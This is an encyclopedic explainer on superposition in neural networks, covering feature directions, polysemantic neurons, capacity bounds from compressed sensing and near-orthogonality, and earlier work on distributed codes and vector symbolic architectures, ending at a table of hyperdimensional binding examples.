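# Superposition in neural networks: how they represent more features than they have dimensions

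## What does it mean to represent more features than dimensions?

A neural network layer uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or a mention of music in a sentence. A layer with 1,000 dimensions can keep at most 1,000 features entirely separate. To represent more, it has to give some of them overlapping directions, which causes errors when those features occur together.

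The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network by working out what its internal parts compute. Many parts respond to several recognisable things rather than one, which makes this work much harder. Superposition is a widely held explanation for why they do. Researchers had speculated about it in earlier papers, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard, demonstrated it in small artificial networks. That paper remains the standard reference.

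### Neurons, features and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, units that each output one number. A neuron typically takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to the result. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The list of outputs from a layer's m neurons is its activation vector h, a point in m-dimensional space.

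Researchers have found many kinds of features in such vectors. The examples in Elhage and colleagues range from curves and dog heads in vision models to the difference between singular and plural in language models. Researchers still disagree about how to define a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the third.

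How does a list of m numbers carry features? In the linear picture, each feature i has a feature direction W_i, a vector in the layer's activation space, and the feature's value x_i sets how much of that vector the layer contains:

h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + ... + x_n W_n

Here n is the number of features. If the directions form the columns of a matrix W, the sum is h = Wx. Only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear. The features themselves are almost certainly complicated, nonlinear functions of the input. One argument for expecting this linear step is that a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of activations, so if a feature has its own direction, the neuron can pick it out in a single step.

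The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions. Its best-known support comes from word embeddings, the vectors by which language models represent words. For example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". This arithmetic is not always reliable. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, scored 75% on one set of analogy tests but under 30% on a larger benchmark. They also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle, are among the counterexamples to the strong version. Superposition requires only the weak version, as long as the features with directions outnumber the dimensions.

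Whether a representation looks linear also depends on which features one looks for. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which use a weighted sum of the activations to predict a property, distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes distinguished "my piece" from "your piece" instead, which showed that the network did represent the board state linearly, but by whose pieces they were rather than by color.

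A space of m dimensions holds at most m mutually perpendicular (orthogonal) directions. With n greater than m, some pair must overlap. The simplest way to read feature i is to take the inner product of h with W_i, which measures how far h extends along that direction. The result is

W_i · h = (W_i · W_i) x_i + the sum over all other features j of (W_i · W_j) x_j

The second part is interference, the contribution from other active features whose directions overlap with W_i. It is zero when the other features' directions are orthogonal to W_i or when those features are absent. A feature is sparse if it is absent from most inputs, as a dog's head is absent from most positions in most images. The sparsity S is the probability that a feature is zero on an input, and p = 1 − S is the probability that it is active. When p is small, features with overlapping directions are rarely active together.

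### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case can be calculated by hand, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features, x_1 and x_2, are each on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise, independently of each other. The layer has one dimension, so h is a single number. The features point in opposite directions, forming an antipodal pair with W = [1, −1], so h = x_1 − x_2.

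A decoder is a rule for estimating each feature from h. Suppose it estimates x_1 as ReLU(h) and x_2 as ReLU(−h). Only four inputs are possible.

| x_1, x_2 | Probability | h | Estimates | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The decoder fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and h is the same as when both are off. The expected error is therefore 2p².

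The alternative is to give the whole dimension to x_1 and drop x_2. If the decoder reads the dropped feature as zero, it makes an error of 1 whenever x_2 is on, so the expected error is p. Sharing has a lower expected error when 2p² < p, which means p is below 1/2. At p = 0.01, the expected error is 0.0002 with sharing, fifty times smaller than the 0.01 from dropping x_2. This comparison slightly favors sharing because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a decoder does better to guess the dropped feature's average value than to guess zero. That guess reduces the error to p(1 − p), so sharing with this ReLU decoder is better only when p is below 1/3, which is still the case for sparse features.

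Raw error is a poor guide to how well a decoder recovers a rare feature, because a constant guess of "off" is nearly always right. The usual score is R², which equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the feature's variance. Perfect recovery scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Each on/off feature here has variance p(1 − p) and error p², so

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p / (1 − p)

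At p = 0.1 this is about 0.89, at p = 0.01 about 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear decoder behaves quite differently. It has to estimate x_1 by a straight-line function of h, and no straight line can stay flat at zero from h = −1 to h = 0 and then climb to 1. The best compromise is p + h/2. For rare features that means an estimate of about one half when x_1 alone is on, and about minus one half when x_2 alone is on. Its R² is exactly 1/2 at every p. Rarity does not help, because the variance and the error shrink together. The ReLU helps because it removes the negative reading that x_2 produces on x_1's direction. (For common features the ranking reverses: above p = 1/3 the straight line is the better decoder.)

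A feature can have a direction of its own even if no linear readout can recover it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, therefore distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each feature's value to within a small error. The antipodal pair is linearly represented but not linearly accessible, and the difference affects how many features a layer can hold. It also means that a mediocre linear probe score on a real network does not show that the feature is missing.

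### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single feature is monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons are easy to find. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions vision-model neurons that fire on such unrelated subjects as poetry and dice. Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. The essay was written to keep researchers from conflating the two.

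If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, because every feature has to affect at least one neuron. But neurons can also respond to several features without superposition. For example, a layer of two neurons can represent two features along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each neuron carries one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, one neuron outputs (x_1 − x_2)/√2 and the other outputs (x_1 + x_2)/√2. Both neurons now respond to both features, and someone who studied them one at a time would call them polysemantic. Yet the two directions are still orthogonal, so reading along either one returns its feature exactly, with no interference from the other.

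In some layers, there is no reason to expect features to line up with neurons. We can apply any invertible linear transformation to a model's word embeddings, and its inverse to the weights that follow, without changing what the model computes, even though the meaning of every coordinate changes. Elhage and colleagues describe such a layer as having a non-privileged basis. Their other example is the residual stream of a transformer, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. An activation function such as the ReLU prevents such arbitrary changes of basis because it acts on each coordinate separately. Rotating, applying a ReLU and rotating back is not the same as applying the ReLU alone. The coordinates of that layer form a privileged basis, and many interpretability researchers reserve the word "neuron" for them.

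A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but does not force them to. The same essay gives the example of approximating the product of two inputs, x and y, with ReLU neurons. One natural way uses the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, so the neurons respond to x + y and to x − y. A researcher who varied x and y one at a time would see neurons responding to both, even though the problem has only two dimensions and two quantities to represent. The essay acknowledges that x + y and x − y could be considered the real features here. It still suggests that superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity in real models. Neurons can also be useful units of study even when features don't align with them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons can describe a language model's features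 as sparsely as the dictionaries of directions that researchers train to replace them.

### Defining superposition

Because neurons can mislead in this way, definitions of superposition refer to feature directions. Elhage and colleagues (2022) say that a linear representation exhibits superposition if the matrix W^T W is not invertible. The entry in row i and column j of this matrix is the inner product W_i · W_j. The matrix is n by n, but at most m of its rows are linearly independent, so it is not invertible when there are more features than dimensions. Under this definition, the rotated pair correctly counts as having no superposition, because rotation leaves every inner product unchanged.

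The test doesn't measure whether the features can be recovered. Neither W = [1, −1] nor W = [1, 1] gives an invertible matrix. But with W = [1, 1], h = x_1 + x_2, so h = 1 whenever exactly one feature is on, and the information about which one is lost. For the same independent on/off features, no decoder gets above R² = 1/2, however rare the features are. The code W = [1, 0] also gives a non-invertible matrix, and it simply discards the second feature.

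Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, therefore require two things of a set of features in superposition:

- **Overlap.** Every feature in the set has a nonzero inner product with at least one other feature in the set.
- **Recovery.** A single decoder recovers every feature in the set with R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a stated tolerance.

The antipodal pair meets the definition when p is at most ε/(1 + ε). At a tolerance of 0.1, each feature can be active on at most one input in eleven. The rotated pair fails the overlap condition, and W = [1, 1] fails the recovery condition at any tolerance below one half. The definition requires recovery only on average over the inputs, so it permits occasional complete failures, such as when both features in the antipodal pair are active.

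Prieto and colleagues distinguish linear superposition, where a linear decoder meets the tolerance, from non-linear superposition, where only a non-linear decoder does. At tolerances below one half, the antipodal pair is an example of non-linear superposition. Linear superposition becomes possible when features are correlated, because interference can then provide useful evidence. For example, "December" in a text makes "Christmas" more likely.

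The newer definition also has problems. It allows any decoder, and with a clever enough one even W = [1, 2] stores two on/off features perfectly, because h takes a different value for each of the four inputs. The next layer in a real network may not have such a decoder available. The definition can also hold when features do not outnumber dimensions, as with two oblique directions in a plane. That kind of overlap may not be a property of the model. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) stress in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that invertible linear maps do not in general preserve angles, and in a non-privileged basis such a map can change the angle between two feature directions without changing the model's behaviour. However, no such map can make three directions in a plane mutually orthogonal.

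Shi and colleagues define the packing degree as the largest number of features that satisfy both conditions with a decoder from a stated class, divided by m. A value above 1 means there are more recoverable features than dimensions. For sparse features and a tolerance below one half, the antipodal pair has a packing degree of 2 with the ReLU decoder and 0 if only linear decoders are allowed.

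## How many features can a layer hold in principle?

Elhage and colleagues gave two mathematical reasons to think that a layer can represent many more features than it has dimensions. High-dimensional spaces have room for a huge number of nearly orthogonal directions, and one can often recover a sparse vector after compressing it into fewer dimensions. Near-orthogonality describes pairs of directions, but a layer with several active features contains a sum of directions, which is the case the second reason covers. How many features a layer can hold depends on k, the number of features active at once, and on the decoder that reads them.

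### Nearly orthogonal directions

The coherence of n feature directions of length 1 is the largest absolute inner product |W_i · W_j| between any two of them. If the coherence is 0, the directions are orthogonal, so n can be at most m, the layer's number of dimensions. Allowing a small positive coherence μ raises this limit greatly.

Random directions are enough to show this. Let each direction have m entries, and flip a coin to decide whether each entry is 1/√m or −1/√m. The inner product of two such directions is the average of m random signs, so it is typically about 1/√m in size. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent random quantities, limits how often it is much larger:

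P(|W_i · W_j| ≥ μ) ≤ 2 exp(−mμ²/2)

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair overlaps by μ or more is below n² exp(−mμ²/2). If n is at most exp(mμ²/4), this probability is below 1, so some set of n directions must have coherence below μ. The guaranteed number of directions therefore grows exponentially with m.

At μ = 0.1, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and about 22 trillion in 12,288 dimensions, the width of OpenAI's GPT-3. But in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, it guarantees only six, far fewer than the 768 coordinate axes. Luisto (2025) warns in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors in a few specific large dimensions* that results of this type tend to give poor estimates below several thousand dimensions. These results are lower bounds, and careful arrangements can fit more directions than random ones.

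The general theorem behind this argument is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that any n points can be mapped into a space with order log n/ε² dimensions while preserving all distances between them to within a factor of 1 ± ε. Applying it to the origin and n orthogonal unit vectors produces n nearly orthogonal directions, because lengths and distances determine inner products. *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* (Larsen and Nelson, 2016) proves that some sets of points need this many dimensions for nearly every useful value of ε, even if the map is nonlinear. *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) settles the remaining cases, where ε is close to 1/√n and slightly fewer dimensions suffice.

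Garg and colleagues use a theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon, which implies that n nearly orthogonal directions with coherence μ need at least on the order of log n/(μ² log(1/μ)) dimensions, for μ between 1/√n and 1/2. So at a fixed coherence, n cannot grow faster than exponentially in the number of dimensions m.

### How much overlap is unavoidable?

Coherence describes only the worst pair. The total overlap has a simple lower bound, which follows from the matrix W^T W of all inner products. Each direction has length 1, so the n diagonal entries are all 1, and the eigenvalues sum to n. At most m eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, m numbers with sum n have squares that sum to at least n²/m. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all squared entries of the matrix, so subtracting the diagonal gives

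the sum over all i ≠ j of (W_i · W_j)² ≥ n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m

For example, five features in two dimensions must have a total squared overlap of at least 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. A regular pentagon achieves this minimum. Each direction has two neighbors at 72 degrees, with overlap 0.309, and two at 144 degrees, with overlap −0.809. The squares of these four numbers sum to 1.5, so the total for all five directions is 7.5.

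Sets of directions that meet the bound are called tight frames. They satisfy WW^T = (n/m)I, where I is the identity matrix, so they cover every direction equally. But a tight frame can still be useless for storing features. With n = 4,096 and m = 512, one tight frame consists of eight copies of each coordinate axis, so no decoder can tell which of the eight features sharing an axis is active.

Spreading the overlap evenly avoids such duplicates, but there is a limit to how small the largest overlap can be. The largest squared overlap must be at least the average over all n(n − 1) ordered pairs, which gives the Welch bound:

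coherence ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

For n = 4,096 and m = 512, this is about 0.04. Directions meet the Welch bound only if they form an equiangular tight frame, which is a tight frame where every pair has the same absolute overlap. The pentagon isn't one, because its worst overlap of 0.809 exceeds its Welch bound of 0.612. The Welch bound never exceeds 1/√m, however many features there are, so Alon's theorem is more informative for very large n.

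These overlaps limit what a linear decoder can recover on average. Suppose the n features are uncorrelated and each has variance σ². Shi and colleagues show that reading each feature along its own direction gives a total squared error of at least σ²n(n − m)/m. Better readout vectors can reduce this minimum to σ²(n − m), but no further, because the readings pass through only m dimensions. The average R² of a linear decoder is therefore at most m/n, regardless of sparsity. For the antipodal pair, n = 2 and m = 1, which gives the value of 1/2.

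Readings with a low R² can still show which features are on. In any tight frame with n = 4,096 and m = 512, the squared overlaps of one feature with all the others sum to n/m − 1 = 7. If the features are independently on with probability p = 0.001, about four are on at a time, and the interference has a variance of 7p(1 − p), or about 0.007. This is seven times the variance of the feature, so R² is about −6, which is worse than always guessing the average. But the standard deviation of the interference is only about 0.08, while the reading rises by 1 when the feature turns on. If the overlaps are evenly spread, a threshold halfway up will almost always distinguish on from off. R² is low because small errors on thousands of inactive features add up, and a threshold removes those errors.

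### Three directions at 120 degrees

Even directions that are as far apart as possible can fail when several features are active. Consider three features in two dimensions, with directions at 120 degrees to each other:

W_1 = (1, 0), W_2 = (−1/2, √3/2), W_3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

This is an equiangular tight frame with an overlap of −1/2 between every pair of directions. Suppose the feature values cannot be negative, and the decoder takes the inner product of h with each direction and applies a ReLU.

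| Active features | Readings before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| x = (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1/2, −1/2) | (1, 0, 0) |
| x = (1, 1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, −1) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| x = (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The ReLU decoder is exact when one feature is active. When two are active, it identifies the right features but halves their values. When three are equally active, their directions cancel and h is the zero vector, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

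Adding the same amount to all three features never changes h. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by treating the features as amounts of red, green and blue. A dark red, (1/3, 0, 0), then has the same representation as a salmon color, (1, 2/3, 2/3). If at most two of the three colors can be present, the ambiguity disappears. A decoder can find any three values that produce h and subtract the smallest from all three. This recovers x = (1, 1, 0) exactly, where the ReLU decoder recovered only half of each value. The feature directions are the same for both decoders, but the second uses the input's sparsity.

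### Recovering sparse sums

Sparse coding, the general version of this problem, is the task of writing a vector h as a weighted sum of only a few directions from a large dictionary. Compressed sensing is the theory of when a sparse vector x can be recovered from a shorter vector h of m measurements. A vector is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero.

Two different k-sparse inputs x and x′ are indistinguishable if Wx = Wx′. Their difference v = x − x′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, and Wv = 0. The restricted isometry property rules this out by requiring W to approximately preserve the length of every such vector:

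(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Wv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖², for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries

Any δ below 1 guarantees that different k-sparse inputs produce different activations. This condition is stronger than near-orthogonality between pairs because it applies to sums of up to 2k directions.

The decoder still has to find x. Trying every possible set of k active features would take far too long when n is large. Basis pursuit instead finds the vector x′ with the smallest sum of absolute values, |x′_1| + ... + |x′_n|, among all vectors satisfying Wx′ = h. This is a convex optimization problem, which computers can solve efficiently. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, cites Emmanuel Candès's standard guarantee that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector exactly if δ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If h contains a small amount of noise,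 the error in the answer remains small too.

Random directions satisfy this condition with high probability once m reaches order k log(n/k). As in the earlier argument about pairs, the probability that a random W badly distorts the length of any one vector shrinks exponentially as m grows. W must now avoid such distortion for every choice of k active features from n. There are at most (en/k)^k such choices, where e ≈ 2.718, and the logarithm of this number is of order k log(n/k). For ten active features out of a million, k log(n/k) is about 115, and the required width is a constant multiple of this, far below one million.

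These guarantees depend on properties of W that a trained network may not have. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes such a property, that W is "well-behaved", as part of its version of the linear representation hypothesis. The guarantees also assume that the decoder is given W. A researcher who sees only activations must first find the feature directions, which is a separate problem.

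### Reading features with one linear map

A network layer doesn't run basis pursuit in a single step. Its neurons compute fixed weighted sums, so Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be if a single linear map has to read every feature. They allowed a separate readout vector V_i for each feature and required

|V_i · Wx − x_i| < ε

for every feature i and every k-sparse x with values between −1 and 1.

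One solution is to use nearly orthogonal directions, with coherence below ε/k, and to read each feature out along its own direction. At most k active features can interfere with a reading, and each contributes less than ε/k, so the total error is below ε. Coherence μ requires on the order of log n/μ² dimensions, so setting μ = ε/k gives a width of order k² log n/ε².

With the constants from the random construction, representing n = 4,096 features with ten active and ε = 0.5 requires about 13,300 dimensions. The guarantee is useless at this size, because 4,096 dimensions would be enough to give every feature its own. For n = 1,000,000, the same formula gives only about 22,100 dimensions, or one for every 45 features, because log n grows slowly.

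Garg and colleagues also proved that better readout vectors cannot avoid most of this cost. For a fixed ε, any linear readout needs a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(n/k), provided that n is large enough relative to k. The proof works as follows:

1. The matrix V^T W of all the responses has rank at most m, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. If m is too small, Alon's theorem implies that every group of about n/(4k) features contains a pair in which one feature changes the other's reading by more than ε/k.
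2. Interfering pairs must then be so common that at least one readout responds this strongly to 2k other features. This step uses Turán's theorem, a result about how many connections a network of points can have without containing a large fully connected group.
3. Some of these responses may be positive and others negative, but at least k have the same sign. Activating those k features together pushes the reading off by more than ε.

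For every k-sparse input, the linear readout needs nearly k² dimensions and basis pursuit needs only about k, ignoring logarithms. The linear readout needs more dimensions even though it may be off by ε, while basis pursuit must be exact. (The linear result restricts feature values to a bounded range because its tolerance is a fixed amount.) Basis pursuit needs fewer because it adapts its answer to the features that are active, whereas a linear readout applies the same weights to every input.

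Adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear readout does not remove the k² requirement. For on/off features, Garg and colleagues showed that if such a decoder outputs a positive number exactly when a feature is on, the linear reading before the ReLU must already separate on from off. The ReLU can remove small errors, as it does for the antipodal pair, but it cannot correct a reading that is higher when the feature is off than when it is on.

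Their results also show that feature directions don't have to be nearly orthogonal to each other, as long as each readout vector is nearly orthogonal to the *other* features' directions. For example, one can add a large common vector to every feature direction and a different common vector to every readout vector, with the two common vectors nearly orthogonal to each other and to all the original vectors. All the feature directions then point almost the same way, yet the readings barely change. This construction requires long vectors. If the feature directions and readout vectors all have lengths close to 1, the feature directions must be nearly orthogonal to each other.

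### Worst cases and typical cases

The k² requirement comes from inputs in which all the active features interfere with one reading with the same sign. On a typical input, positive and negative interference partly cancel. If the feature directions are random, k active features produce a total interference of about √(k/m), so keeping it below ε requires a width m proportional to k rather than k².

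Vompa makes this precise. For random directions and any one set of k active features, chosen independently of those directions, reading each feature along its own direction gives an error below ε on every feature with probability at least 1 − η if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/η)

This version of the formula assumes no noise. With k = 10, n = 1,000,000, ε = 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, it gives about 1,530 dimensions, compared with 22,100 for the guarantee that covers every input. Vompa also simulated random directions in up to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting, and found failure rates close to those predicted by a Gaussian approximation of the same argument. The simulations test the mathematics rather than trained networks, where features that occur together may have related directions.

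Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for the decoder ReLU(W^T h + b), the form Elhage and colleagues used in their toy models. The decoder only has to identify which on/off features are active. If features turn on independently and their directions form a tight frame with low coherence, it succeeds with high probability as long as the expected number of active features is well below m/log n. If it must succeed on every input, the limit on active features is of order √m for equiangular tight frames.

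One of the paper's examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, with every pair overlapping by 1/7 or −1/7. In the worst case, k active features raise an inactive feature's reading to k/7 and lower an active feature's reading to 1 − (k − 1)/7. A threshold is guaranteed to separate active from inactive features only if k/7 is less than 1 − (k − 1)/7, which requires k to be at most 3. But the paper also shows the decoder correctly identifying six active features in one input, because the overlaps partly cancel.

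| Decoder | Inputs covered | Accuracy | Sufficient width, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | Every k-sparse input | Exact | k log(n/k) |
| Linear readout (Garg and colleagues) | Every k-sparse input with values from −1 to 1 | Error below ε on each feature | k² log n/ε² |
| Linear readout (Vompa) | One set of k active features, with random directions | Error below ε on each feature, with high probability | k log n/ε² |
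| Linear readout with bias and ReLU (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) | Features on independently, k on average | Correct set of active features, with high probability | k log n |

A network can also decode features over several layers. Vompa describes iterative methods such as orthogonal matching pursuit, which finds the feature with the strongest reading, subtracts the contribution of the features found so far, and repeats. Transformers can in principle implement some iterative sparse decoders across their layers. A network could therefore use features that a one-step linear probe cannot read, but this does not show that trained networks do so.

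### Directions and bits

All these results treat activations as real numbers with unlimited precision. One dimension can then store any number of on/off features, just as W = [1, 2] stores two. If their "directions" are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the binary digits of h show which features are on. But the hundredth feature changes h by less than one part in 10²⁹, so any realistic amount of noise would erase it.

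To set a limit that accounts for precision, suppose that each coordinate lies between −R and R and that a decoder can distinguish values only if they are at least Δ apart. Shi and colleagues note that m coordinates then have at most (1 + 2R/Δ)^m distinguishable combinations, so they can carry at most

m log₂(1 + 2R/Δ) bits

A layer with 512 dimensions and 256 distinguishable values per coordinate can carry 4,096 bits. Specifying which ten of a million features are on takes about 178 bits, well below that limit. But if all million features could be on or off in any combination, specifying them would take a million bits, and no arrangement of directions would let the layer represent every combination.

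Compressed sensing is close to the best possible when each coordinate carries a fixed number of bits. There are at least (n/k)^k ways to choose k active features from n, so specifying one choice takes at least k log₂(n/k) bits. The width must therefore be at least of order k log(n/k), whatever the code or decoder. A layer could instead list the index and value of each active feature, which takes only 2k numbers, but each index must be precise enough to identify one feature out of n. Vompa points out that a small error in an index would produce a completely different feature.

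A large number of directions can carry very little information. The 28,000 nearly orthogonal directions guaranteed in 4,096 dimensions carry less than 15 bits if exactly one is active at a time, while two coordinates with 256 possible values each could carry 16. The directions also take up memory in the network's weights. Jain showed that storing enough information to reproduce every inner product among n unit vectors to within ε takes on the order of n log(2 + ε²n)/ε² bits in the worst case, for ε between 2/√n and 1/2. At a fixed ε, the memory needed per direction grows only logarithmically with n, so the total grows slightly faster than the number of features.

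## Which earlier fields studied shared codes?

Elhage and colleagues related superposition to earlier research on compressed sensing and on distributed, dense and population codes. Research on these codes examines how a group of units can jointly represent many things. Some of it describes codes that represent more features than there are units, but much of it concerns units that represent features jointly even though there are enough units for each feature to have its own.

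### Local and distributed codes

Connectionists, who model thought with networks of simple units, distinguish local codes from distributed ones. A local code gives each entity its own unit. A distributed code represents each entity by a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart compared the two in *Distributed Representations* (1986).

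Local codes are easy to understand, and several entities can be active at once without confusion. But every new concept needs a spare unit with suitable connections. In a network of a million units, each with random connections to 10,000 others, the chance that even one unit connects to a particular six others is about one in a million. A distributed code can represent a new concept with a new pattern over the existing units, and it also generalizes. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the connections from the units active for chimpanzees, and its response to gorillas changes too because the patterns overlap. When items are unrelated, this effect only causes errors, which Hinton and colleagues called interference.

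A distributed code does not have to involve superposition. Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* uses the example of a big yellow Volkswagen. Three units, one each for size, color and make, could represent this car and many others without overlap between features. Researchers disagree about where such composition ends and superposition begins.

Coarse coding is a distributed code for continuous quantities such as position. Each unit responds to any point within a wide zone, and the zones overlap, so the set of active units narrows down where the point is. Hinton and colleagues measured accuracy by how often this set changes as a point moves along a line, which happens whenever the point crosses the edge of a zone. For m units with zones of radius r in a space of d dimensions, the number of crossings is proportional to m r^(d−1). For a feature with six parameters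 (d = 6), doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵ = 32. If each unit has a small, separate zone instead, accuracy grows only as the sixth root of m, so doubling the accuracy takes 64 times as many units.

This works only if the features are sparse. When several points fall inside the same zones, the active units no longer show which combination of points is present. As a rough rule, Hinton and colleagues recommended zones about as wide as the distance between points that are present together.

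Their chapter also describes a code for more words than units. The network maps written words to meanings through a middle layer. Each middle unit responds to a set of w words, and each word activates u middle units. A middle unit sends input to every semantic feature found in the meaning of any word in its set, and a semantic feature turns on only if all u active units support it. The correct word's features always pass this test. A wrong feature passes only if each of the u sets happens to contain another word with that feature. If each feature belongs to a fraction p of word meanings, the probability of this is

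f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u

With w = 40, u = 10 and p = 0.01, f is about 0.000013, even though there are w/u = 4 words per middle unit. With p = 0.1, f rises to 0.85 and the code is useless. Like the antipodal pair, this code depends on rare features and a nonlinear readout that filters out interference.

Hinton and colleagues also trained a network of this type, but it had 20 words and 20 middle units, so it did not test whether training finds a code for more words than units. After long training, it produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing a middle unit typically increased errors slightly on several words rather than erasing one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those it produced the exact meaning of a different word.

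Distributed codes also differ in how many units each pattern uses. The table compares codes for 100 on/off units. Storing several items turns on every unit that any of them uses, so an absent item looks present if the stored items together use all of its units. The last column assumes random patterns.

| Code | Units on per item | Possible patterns | Chance that five stored items make a given absent item look present |
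|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Sparse distributed | 10 | about 10¹³ | below 1 in 10,000 |
| Dense | 50 | about 10²⁹ | about 1 in 5 |

A dense code has the most patterns but represents several items at once poorly, because five items together turn on about 97% of the units. A sparse distributed code has fewer patterns but can represent several items at once.

### Binding

A mixture may not show which items belong together, even if every item in it is recognizable. Suppose some units represent a dot's horizontal position and others its vertical position. A pair of dots at the top left and bottom right activates the units for top, bottom, left and right, but so does a pair at the top right and bottom left. Hinton and colleagues called this the binding problem. Giving every combination its own unit would solve it but require many units.

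Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed a general solution. It describes a structure as a set of roles and fillers, such as the positions in a word and the letters that occupy them. Each role has a vector r_i, and its filler has a vector f_i. Their tensor product f_i ⊗ r_i is a grid containing every product of an entry of f_i with an entry of r_i. The network adds these grids together on the same units:

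T = f_1 ⊗ r_1 + f_2 ⊗ r_2 + ...

We read the filler of role i by multiplying T by a vector u_i whose inner product is 1 with r_i and 0 with every other role vector. The product is f_i because every other term becomes zero. Smolensky proved that this recovers each filler exactly if the role vectors in use are linearly independent, even if they are not orthogonal.

At most m vectors in m dimensions can be linearly independent, so exact recovery stops once there are more roles than role dimensions. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky uses the term graceful saturation for the way role patterns gradually become harder to tell apart near this limit. By contrast, a code with a dedicated group of units for each role works until the groups run out, and then cannot store any more.

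Smolensky also noted that local and distributed versions of a code behave the same way in a network with only linear units, with some exceptions, such as the effects of damage. Nonlinear units break this equivalence for the same reason that an activation function gives a layer a privileged basis.

Tensor products require many units. A 100-entry role and a 100-entry filler together need 10,000 units, and nesting one structure inside another multiplies the size again.

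### Vector symbolic architectures

In vector symbolic architectures, every vector has the same number of dimensions. These architectures include Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations and Pentti Kanerva's hyperdimensional computing. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) describes their two main operations, bundling and binding. Bundling resembles addition and combines several vectors into a set. Binding resembles the tensor product and can link a role to a filler. Retrieval gives a noisy result, so a clean-up step compares it with a list of known vectors and returns the most similar one.

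Plate's vectors have random Gaussian entries, and he bound them by circular convolution:

(a ⊛ b)_j = the sum over i of a_i b_(j−i)

The indices wrap around, so binding two vectors of m entries gives another vector of m entries rather than a grid of m². Hyperdimensional computing can use vectors of random 1s and −1s, which are easy to bind by hand because we multiply them entry by entry. The following record uses eight dimensions to describe a small red square.

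| Pair | Role vector | Filler vector | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| color: red | (1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1) |
| shape: square | (−1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, 1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1) |
| size: small | (1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1) | (−1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1) | (−1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1) |

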